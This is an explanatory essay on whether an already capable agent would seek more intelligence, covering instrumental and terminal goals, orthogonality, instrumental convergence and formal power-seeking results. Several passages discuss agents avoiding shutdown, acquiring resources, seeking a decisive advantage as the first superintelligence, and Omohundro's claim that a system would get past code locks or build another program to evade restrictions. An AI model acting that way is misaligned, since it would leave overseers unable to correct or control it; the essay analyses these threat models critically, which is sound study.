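# Is greater intelligence useful to an agent that already solves most of its problems? Intelligence as a means and as an end

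## What does it mean to value intelligence as a means or as an end?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about certain outcomes. A person is an agent, and so is a program that picks routes for delivery vans. Some agents can choose to become more intelligent, for example by studying, buying more computing power or, if they are software, rewriting parts of their own code. An agent may want more intelligence as a means, because better planning would help it bring about the outcomes it wants. It may also want more intelligence as an end, whether or not anything else comes of it.

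The difference matters for AI alignment, the problem of making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want", as Tarsney (2025) puts it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A standard argument, known as instrumental convergence, holds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to become more capable. The argument looks strongest for an agent that performs poorly. The benefit of greater capability is less obvious for an agent that already finds good solutions to most of the problems known from human experience, and it depends partly on whether the agent cares about anything besides those solutions.

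Saying that a system "wants" or "cares about" an outcome is shorthand for saying that it selects its actions by how well they promote that outcome. The system need not feel anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that nobody would normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, yet many people pursue that goal because it averts trouble.

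Suppose an agent plans deliveries for a city. To begin with, it wants parcels delivered on time and at low cost. Its work consists of 100 kinds of problem, such as ordering the stops on a route, fitting parcels into a van, getting round a closed bridge, and keeping vaccines cold in August. The agent already finds good solutions, though not necessarily the best possible ones, to 95 of these kinds of problem, but it does not for the other five. These invented numbers don't show how often each kind of problem comes up or how serious a failure is.

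### Intelligence, capability and wisdom

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given end. The definition deliberately covers how well an agent finds means and leaves out whether its ends are good. Bostrom illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He always prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan impeccably around his preference and would then count as highly intelligent.

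Capability is broader than intelligence. It is what an agent can achieve with its intelligence, knowledge, speed and tools. If the city gives the delivery planner a live traffic feed, the planner will solve more problems without reasoning any better. Some well-known definitions of intelligence are closer to capability. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and a similar one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Under both definitions, an agent's intelligence depends on how likely it is to succeed, which depends on more than reasoning.

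The difference between intelligence and capability matters in practice for an agent that already does well, because more intelligence is only one way to get more capability. The planner might do better to ask for ten more vans. Bostrom also treats better technology and more resources as separate things for an agent to seek, and observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. The distinction is less clear for software. Bostrom counts more efficient algorithms that would let a program's mental functions run faster as technology, but one could as easily call them a change to the mind.

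According to *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how to govern optimization in AI systems, intelligence means accepting a goal and optimizing within it, whereas wisdom means asking whether the goal merits the effort. The paper concedes that the boundary isn't sharp. Suppose the planner meets its deadlines by sending vans past a primary school just as the children come out. It may have reasoned flawlessly, but skill at finding means doesn't settle whether the end, punctual parcels, is worth the danger. Müller and Cannon draw a related line between instrumental intelligence, which serves a given goal, and general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. An agent that wanted more of this general intelligence might be looking for better goals as well as better plans, whereas one that wanted more intelligence in Bostrom's sense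 would be looking only for better plans.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. AI researchers often call this a "terminal goal". An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps achieve a final goal.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone wants chocolate, so they want to drive to the supermarket, so they want their car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and they take the keys back out of their pocket. They wanted the keys only as part of the plan for getting chocolate. In a well-functioning mind, all instrumental goals behave like this, lasting only as long as they are useful, according to *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

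The same essay by Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with a very simple model of a decision-maker. The model has a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action is the value of every possible outcome weighted by its probability and summed:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

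The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In Yudkowsky's example, a woman has pneumonia and her sibling must decide whether to give her penicillin. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so these are also the expected utilities of the two actions, and the sibling gives her the penicillin. The utility function does not include penicillin, which matters only because it changes her probability of survival. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the choice would flip even though the utility function had not changed. Final goals are part of the utility function, whereas instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what.

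We can test whether an agent values intelligence as an end by asking whether it would still want more if the increase changed no other outcome it cares about. The word "other" is needed because an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake cares about the increase itself.

To apply the test to the delivery planner, suppose someone offers it an upgrade and it is certain that every parcel will arrive at the same minute and the same cost with or without it. The planner's utility is U = D + wI, where D is the value of the deliveries, I is the planner's own intelligence, and w is the weight, zero or more, that it gives to intelligence for its own sake. Since D is the same either way, the upgrade changes expected utility by w times the increase in I, minus the cost of the upgrade. If w is zero, the planner is indifferent to a free upgrade and refuses one at any price. It will pay something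 for the upgrade if w is above zero, even though no delivery improves. An agent can value intelligence both as a means and as an end, and the test then isolates how much it values intelligence as an end.

In standard formal models, as Bostrom explains, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it, so information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. Bostrom adds that such models assume knowledge has no final value, which amounts to setting w at zero.

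The test is clean as a thought experiment but would be much less so on a real agent, because the agent has to believe the supposition. A planner that has always found extra intelligence useful might accept a seemingly useless upgrade as insurance against problems nobody has yet described, and its acceptance would then be no evidence about w. People are hard to read in the same way. Yudkowsky recommends dilemmas such as "would you do X if Y" for finding out where a person's values come from, but warns that they can mislead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) takes a more formal approach, using causal models to define which specific outcomes give an agent its reasons for choosing a policy.

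### Wanting a thing for its own sake and its being good in itself

Moral philosophers have long used a similar procedure, asking why it is good to help people in need, then why that reason is good, and so on until the only answer left is that it just is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces intrinsic value this way. It also describes G. E. Moore's isolation test, which involves imagining that a thing exists entirely by itself and judging whether its existence would be good. Unlike the test above, which identifies what an agent wants, these procedures are meant to identify what is good.

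The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) argues that "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value, which philosophers had commonly treated as opposites, belong to two separate distinctions. The distinction between ends and means concerns how we value a thing, whether for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from some other source. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake even though its value depends on the part it plays in their lives. Another philosopher, Shelly Kagan, suggests the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. It may well be good for its own sake, but its value comes from its history, which another pen with the same ink and nib would lack.

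Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, adds cases in which people value something for its own sake although it isn't valuable in that way. A miser values money like this, although money is only useful, and a child values a tattered teddy bear like this, although Langton supposes the bear has no value at all. Similarly, an agent could want intelligence as an end even if intelligence were only useful or had no value, so its wanting doesn't show that intelligence is valuable as an end.

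*Terminal Value*, an entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek in the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, gives "intrinsic value" as another name for a terminal value and "extrinsic" as another name for instrumental, which is the pairing Korsgaard objected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "intrinsic" for what is valuable for its own sake, out of respect for tradition, though it notes the problem. The question about agents is about ends and means. Wanting intelligence as an end means having it in one's utility function, whatever intelligence may be worth in itself.

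### Why either kind of agent is possible

The usual justification for setting w at zero, or at some large number, for an agent of any intelligence is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, the axes are at right angles, and nearly every point is a possible agent. A mind far more intelligent than any human might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

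The "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that a combination can be possible but hard to build.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent with a given goal is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that the only difficulty it has in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself. He argues that if aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that simply wants paperclips has the same factual questions to answer, and wanting them should not make the answers harder to find.

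Yudkowsky's page also applies the thesis to curiosity. A sufficiently intelligent agent can do science well without valuing it as an end. Someone who objects that a paperclip maximizer with no love of knowledge would neglect electromagnetism, and fall behind more curious rivals, has already noticed that studying electromagnetism helps make paperclips. A sufficiently intelligent agent would notice this too. Similarly, a delivery planner with w at zero can improve its own reasoning to exactly the extent that this helps it deliver parcels.

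The thesis equally allows for a planner that treats intelligence as the goal. A utility function can assign a value to the agent's own intelligence, just as it can to any other feature of an outcome, such as a parcel arriving on time. This case is close to the reverse of Bostrom's exception, the mind that wants to be stupid. An agent with modest intelligence that strongly wants more, and has the means to modify itself, probably won't stay modestly intelligent for long. This doesn't contradict the thesis if the thesis is only about which agents can exist at a given moment. *General purpose intelligence* defends a restricted version of the thesis in this sense, and does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time.

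Some works, including *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), reject the separation of intelligence from values because they hold that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start. Even if the separation thesis is true, it shows only that different values of w are possible, and gives no probability that a real planner will have any particular one.

### Helping, pursuing and wanting for its own sake

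Whether more capability would help the delivery planner depends on its goals and circumstances, not on whether the planner thinks so. Langton points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. An upgrade could likewise be very useful to the planner even if the planner has never considered one. The upgrade could also be useless, if the five unsolved kinds of problem are ones that no amount of reasoning would fix, such as delivering a parcel to an island when there is no boat.

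The planner might not pursue more capability even if it would help. To pursue it, the planner must have some action available that changes itself or its tools, must recognise the benefit, and must rate that action above the alternatives. It could also pursue an upgrade that does it no good because it forecast the results wrongly. Bostrom defines convergent instrumental values as things whose attainment would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, and infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He supports this inference by remarking that more intelligent agents are more likely to see what is useful to them. Tarsney links usefulness to pursuit by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility, and grants that this is a substantive assumption.

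Whether the planner could want more capability for its own sake depends on its utility function. As with intelligence, the test is whether the planner would still give anything up for more speed, knowledge or skill if the deliveries stayed the same. A planner with w at zero may still want upgrades very badly, if late parcels count heavily against its utility and upgrades take few resources. So a city that watches its planner buy computing power cannot tell from the purchases alone whether the planner cares only about parcels or also about its own intelligence. The two kinds of planner may behave alike as long as the extra power keeps improving deliveries. The difference becomes visible once the deliveries have little room left to improve, which may be close to where a planner that already solves 95 problems out of 100 stands.

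## Why would an agent with almost any goal want to be more capable?

Greater capability helps an agent achieve almost any goal, from delivering parcels to making paperclips. Bostrom credits two papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with pioneering this line of argument.

### Omohundro's drive to self-improve

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro considers any system, whatever its internal design, that looks ahead and picks the actions it believes are most likely to meet its goals. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applies the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

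Such a system can change its own software or hardware. Most actions help only once. A delivery planner that spots a shortcut saves time on one round, but if it rewrites its route-finding algorithm, it saves time on every later round. Omohundro argues that because self-changes last, they "can provide huge benefits to a system", and systems will be highly motivated to find them. They will also want to study themselves first, since a careless change could do lasting damage.

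An agent that already does well may have only small improvements left to make, so how long their benefits last matters a great deal. Suppose the planner loses a week's worth of deliveries to an upgrade that then raises the value of each day's deliveries by 10 percent. It makes up the loss in 70 days. If the upgrade raises their value by only 0.1 percent, that takes 7,000 days, or about 19 years. The upgrade would still be worthwhile for a planner that will run for a century, but not if the city replaces its software every five years, unless the replacement inherits the improvement.

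The word "drive" is easy to misread. Omohundro uses it to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In an earlier talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he describes drives as economic pressures. An agent can resist a drive that conflicts with its top-level goals, but it gives something up by doing so. Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests a felt urge, which was the point of his remark about tax returns. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this mistake to assuming that everyone on an aeroplane enjoys buying tickets.

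Omohundro's other paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists four drives that he expects self-improving systems to have: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Efficiency is the closest to what a capable agent might still want, since it means doing the same tasks better with the same resources. It doesn't always call for more intelligence. In the Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro compares an agent's design to a body that has to divide its space between heart and lungs. If a little more heart would do more good than the same amount of lung, the heart should take space from the lungs until a little more of either would help equally. He applies the same principle to memory, which a rational agent keeps only to make better decisions later. It should store what it learned about tigers in full but might forget an experience that will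 never recur, so an agent could end up knowing less after improving itself this way.

Omohundro calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thinks it is hopeless for designers to try to prevent it. He argues that if they lock a system out of its own code, it will treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion to modifying itself, it might build another program to do the forbidden computation. But as he acknowledges, his argument about barriers applies only when the change would serve the system's goals, so a chess robot that expects no benefit from better code has no reason to get past the lock.

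### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom generalized this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis. In the 2012 version, he argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. If the thesis is true, we can predict something about an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

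Bostrom's thesis is worded more carefully than many summaries of it. He writes "many intelligent agents" in the thesis itself, though the sentence leading up to it has "almost any intelligent agent". A summary of his later book on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes such things as likely sub-goals of "all agents". The word "many" leaves room for exceptions, and an already capable agent could easily be one.

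Arbital proposes a more exact meaning for "almost any goal." It considers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keeps those that could work as utility functions for an agent with realistic computing power. A kind of strategy is convergent if, for at least 90 percent of these utility functions, the best plan anyone could find seems to involve it. The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, as the entry notes, and whether a strategy seems to meet it is a matter of judgment, because nobody has gone through the programs. The definition doesn't prove that any particular strategy is convergent.

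Bostrom argues briefly that better reasoning tends to lead to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects "many types of intelligent agent" to seek cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal, and to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. He spends most of his discussion on the exceptions.

### When more intelligence is not worth having

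Some improvements in rationality are useless to some agents. Suppose the delivery planner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a closed bridge will reopen on Monday, and also a 60 percent chance that it won't. These beliefs are incoherent because the two chances should add up to 100 percent. A bookmaker could offer the planner one ticket that pays £1 if the bridge reopens and another that pays £1 if it stays shut, at 55p each. The planner values each ticket at 60p, so it buys both for £1.10 and gets back £1 whether or not the bridge reopens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and often use it to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

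Bostrom replies that most agents rarely deal with clever bookmakers. An agent that never expects to meet one, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by keeping its incoherent beliefs. It may even gain, because making them coherent takes mental effort. He sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek enhancements it has no use for.

Omohundro is more concerned about such weaknesses. He describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. He argues that evolution removes only the irrationalities that cause trouble in situations animals meet, and the bird's ancestors had not met shiny bumpers. He expects a self-improving system to look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and try to remove them all, though in the AGI-08 talk he adds the condition "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". With that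 condition, he and Bostrom differ mainly over how often the repair will be worth making. The agent has to compare the resources a repair would take with the probability that someone will exploit the weakness, multiplied by the loss. A planner that trades fuel contracts with other firms is more likely to be exploited than one that only sorts parcels.

Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may be able to depend on someone else's intelligence and be indifferent to its own. People constantly rely on others this way, and the IEET summary suggests that this is one reason we are building AI. The planner still needs enough intelligence to tell when the advice is good, and the adviser has to stay available and honest. But a planner that can take its five unsolved kinds of problem to a dependable specialist may have no reason to become one itself.

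Intelligence can also require too many resources. It takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep, so an agent might prefer to have less. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The sea squirt differs from an agent that has already solved most of its problems, because once the larva has found its rock, it never has to look for another. The delivery planner has to solve its 95 kinds of problem again every morning, and it would get worse at them if it gave up the intelligence it uses to solve them. The sea squirt shows only that an agent can do without abilities it will never use again.

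Bostrom also gives exceptions that don't depend on the resources needed to improve. An agent may have a final goal of not knowing certain things, like a reader who doesn't want to hear how a novel ends. Other agents may also respond to what it knows or how clever it is, which can make ignorance useful. For example, a negotiator who can't work out a compromise may be harder to push into one. Bostrom says these considerations all often apply to human beings, who can usually rely on other people's skills and have little use for much of the information around them. The size of the self-help industry is therefore a poor guide to the question, since people pay for some improvements but leave many others alone.

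He makes much the same exceptions for better technology as for greater intelligence, since an agent must weigh the benefits of a technology against the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it, if developing it would take more resources than it was worth, or if the technology might threaten the agent's own stability.

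### The race to be first

Bostrom describes a special case in which a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. The agent's final goals must be "fairly unbounded", so that it can always use more of whatever it wants, and it must be in a position to become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let it shape the future of life from Earth and use all the resources it could reach in space as it preferred.

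Both conditions matter. An agent that wants one city's parcels delivered on time has no obvious use for a galaxy's resources, though Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check that it had made them. An agent with unbounded goals that starts late may find that its competitors have already claimed everything within reach. Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand how agents would reason strategically when they aren't sure whether they have powerful rivals.

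The special case can apply even to an agent that is good at everything it does now. Suppose two delivery planners have good solutions to the same 95 out of 100 kinds of problem. One wants the parcels in its city to arrive on time. The other wants as many parcels as possible to arrive on time, anywhere, for as long as the universe lasts. If the second planner has a real chance of becoming the first superintelligence, it has a very strong reason to improve itself. Its good record in the city hardly weakens that reason, because almost everything it wants lies outside the problems it has already solved. The first planner's record weakens its reason to improve much more, because the solved problems cover most of what it wants.

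Bostrom writes "at least in this special case", so he doesn't rule out other cases. But it would be wrong to quote his conclusion about the value of enhancement as if it applied to agents in general.

### The argument without the exceptions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter". They conclude that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can.

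The word "probably" leaves room for exceptions, but the page doesn't discuss any of Bostrom's, such as when an agent has a reliable adviser or when thinking takes too many resources. This may be partly because Yudkowsky and Soares are answering a different question, whether an AI that became smart enough would correct its own bad goals. They argue that it would fix only what it regarded as flaws. Their argument requires AIs to change themselves, but it depends less on whether every further gain in intelligence would be worth the resources it took.

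*Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, compares instrumental goals to refuelling. Drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel sometimes. It's a good analogy, but the page leaves out the driver whose tank is nearly full, who has no reason to stop. An agent that already finds good solutions to most of its problems may be in the same position, although intelligence, unlike a fuel tank, has no known upper limit.

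Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an agent would ever be fully satisfied, because they expect a real AI to have a strange mixture of goals, at least one of which would probably benefit from large-scale factories and other infrastructure. As a simplification, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* treats an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference as still unsatisfied. This explains why 95 good solutions might not be enough to make an agent stop. But an unsatisfied preference shows only that the agent has something left to gain, and the gain may still be too small to justify the upgrade.

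*Can we just make it lazy?* points out that companies won't want their AIs to be lazy about "thinking better and more clearly". An AI could therefore become more capable because its developers want it to, even if it has no reason of its own.

### What the argument needs

The claim that more capability would help isn't enough by itself. An agent has good reason to carry out a particular upgrade if all of the following are true:

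1. The agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals, and knows that it can change itself or its tools.
2. The upgrade would make it better at achieving those goals.
3. The upgrade would not alter the goals themselves in a way that cancels the benefit.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost, and the agent has no better use for the same time and resources.

An agent could be very good at its work and still not see more computing power as useful. According to Arbital, it would first have to understand that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it has more computing power. Training could also lead an agent to seek computing power without this understanding. If programmers give a learning system more computing power and it starts to do better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the extra power.

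It's easy to forget to compare a strategy with other uses of the same resources. In Arbital's example, a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco could pay $20,000 for a plane ticket. That beats staying at home, but it's a bad plan if someone else sells the same ticket for $400. Similarly, a convergent strategy has to beat the alternatives for most goals, not just beat doing nothing. This is easier to believe of a broad strategy than of a narrow one. "Get more resources somehow" covers so many plans that the best one is quite likely to be among them, but "get more resources by mining them with pickaxes" is much less likely to be the best way.

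The argument is weaker for intelligence than for capability in general. A delivery planner that already reasons well may improve more easily by getting more vans or better traffic data than by becoming more intelligent.

Some accounts also apply the argument repeatedly. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which disputes the conclusion, summarizes the usual story this way: a system that has become somewhat more capable can then improve itself again, and so on. But a system that can improve itself again doesn't necessarily have a reason to. The benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks each time, and one worthwhile upgrade doesn't guarantee that the next will be worthwhile too.

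Neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's establishes how much an already capable agent would gain from an upgrade, or how much it would lose by making one. Even a slight chance of better deliveries would justify an upgrade that used no resources and carried no risk. The planner would need very little reason to try one if it could copy itself, upgrade the copy, test it overnight on last year's routes and keep it only if it did better. If it had to stop the city's deliveries for a month instead, it would have to expect a large benefit from solving the five kinds of problem it can't yet solve, or from solving the other 95 better.

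## Do the formal results show that agents would pursue greater capability?

Bostrom claims that greater intelligence would help agents with many different goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* and Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) both point out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The delivery planner could turn down a useful upgrade for either kind of reason. Installing it might stop deliveries for a month, or the planner, which also gives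 some weight to obeying the law, might have to steal a competitor's software to get it.

Some people reply that self-improvement would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would pursue whatever was useful. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right. A faster planner would finish the same upgrade sooner and miss fewer deliveries, whatever else it wanted. But a planner that strongly disliked being modified would still have a strong reason to avoid the upgrade, however quickly it could finish.

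Whether something "would help" an agent also depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not one full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument requires the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that both undermine the argument's alarming conclusion. His argument is about extreme amounts of resources, so an ordinary upgrade might still promote the delivery planner's goals on either account.

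### Taking resources that the agent can use

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of an argument that had until then been purely philosophical. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent splits its resources among the regions and acts in each one. More resources make more actions possible, and some actions produce further resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it always picks the best sequence of actions it can carry out.

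Their main theorem is about a region the agent doesn't care about. If the agent can get more resources out of that region than it puts in, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from the region. Another theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

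They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or ruined. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about.

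The supply of zeros matters a great deal for an agent that already does well. Suppose the regions it cares about contain 95 ones and five zeros, and it has no energy yet. It needs to burn five bits from somewhere else to turn the zeros into ones. Burning a sixth gains it nothing, so the theorem doesn't require it to. But the model doesn't predict that the agent will stop at five, because resources in this model are never a burden and burning the rest does the agent no harm. A real planner would have to store, guard or maintain whatever it took, and even a small burden of that kind would give it a reason to stop.

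### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, proved results that several later papers have built on. Their model, which Thorstad presents in simplified form, is a Markov decision process. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward overall. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there on average, if we don't know which rewards it is after:

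Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the optimal policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

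Turner and colleagues show that states with more options have more power for most reward functions, and that moving towards more options is usually optimal. By "most" they mean most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and can't come back. There is one room behind the first door and three behind the second, and the agent cares only about which room it ends up in. The rooms are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the rooms, and in 18 of them the best room is behind the second door. Being shut down is like taking the first door, because the agent can then only stay as it is. The theorem therefore implies that avoiding shutdown is usually optimal.

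Thorstad tests this reasoning by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely between them, perhaps counting different sheep in each, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to offer more options than the rest of the environment, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. We could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

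He also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent by shuffling rewards, because an agent maximizes its own values. When he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, he could rob, blackmail or murder her instead. Most ways of shuffling his values among these outcomes would make a crime his best option, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. Likewise, the shuffled versions of the delivery planner include one that values late parcels exactly as much as the real one values punctual parcels. A city that trains and tests its planner on deliveries is unlikely to end up with that version. Shuffling is more informative if we have very little idea what goals the training produced, and some alignment researchers fear this will be true of advanced AI.

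An upgrade that allows new kinds of delivery would count as gaining options in this model. An upgrade that only makes the planner a little faster at its existing work might not, depending on whether a parcel arriving two minutes earlier counts as a different state.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow gives an example in which self-improvement would be irrational. An agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to enhance its own mind to do this, and doing so first would delay the milk.

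Bostrom claims only that many agents are likely to pursue enhancement, so one such case doesn't refute him. To test his claim, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what an agent wants, then draws its desires at random. Each complete way the world might turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies the agent. The numbers have the same average for every world, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. Knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. The agent then maximizes expected utility.

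For any two options, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the agent's favorite, and Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a single known world, while each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability, and all the worlds are different. The value of a gamble is an average over four worlds, so very good and very bad worlds tend to cancel out. The value of the certain option depends on only one world, so it is more likely than either gamble to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the values of the worlds follow a normal distribution, the certain option is best about 40 percent of the time and each of the gambles about 30 percent.

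This bias may count slightly against cognitive enhancement. Gallow notes that an agent can't tell in advance which choices it will make once it is more intelligent, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance. The effect depends on the agent caring separately about every detail of the world. The delivery planner cares about parcels, so it won't mind that an upgrade makes its choice of side streets harder to predict, as long as it is confident the parcels will arrive on time.

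The second bias is towards keeping the desires the agent already has. The third is towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, a game might offer five prizes, one each day, and end when the agent takes one. If the agent's desires are random, it has only a one-in-five chance of liking the first prize best, so it will probably pass that prize up.

This third bias, towards options that lead to more choices, is different from a desire to survive or to gain power. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow finds no bias towards enhancement, technology or resources. He also stresses that an agent can be more likely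 than chance to choose something and still be unlikely to choose it. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

Random desires also make an agent behave strangely. Gallow proves that such an agent, given n options, has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one. If the options are to carry on, to upgrade or to shut down permanently, it has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each. We wouldn't expect a planner built to deliver parcels to shut itself down permanently that often.

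### What a comparison of complete plans leaves out

Critics object that none of Gallow's examples includes an action like cognitive enhancement, which improves the agent's later ability to predict and plan. They think his result about pairs of options is misleading when each option is a long sequence of actions. Whether an agent would pursue enhancement depends on how its best plan begins. That plan may nearly always begin with an upgrade, even if the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, one that begins with an upgrade and one that doesn't.

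Gallow's third bias partly allows for this, because it favours a first step that leads to more plans. But an upgrade can be useful without adding more plans. Suppose a robot in the middle of a long street has ten turns. Each turn it can stay put or walk one metre in either direction, so it can finish in any of 21 places, all within ten metres. If it instead spends the first turn fitting itself with a motor, it can move five metres at a time for the remaining nine turns and finish in any of 19 places, up to 45 metres away.

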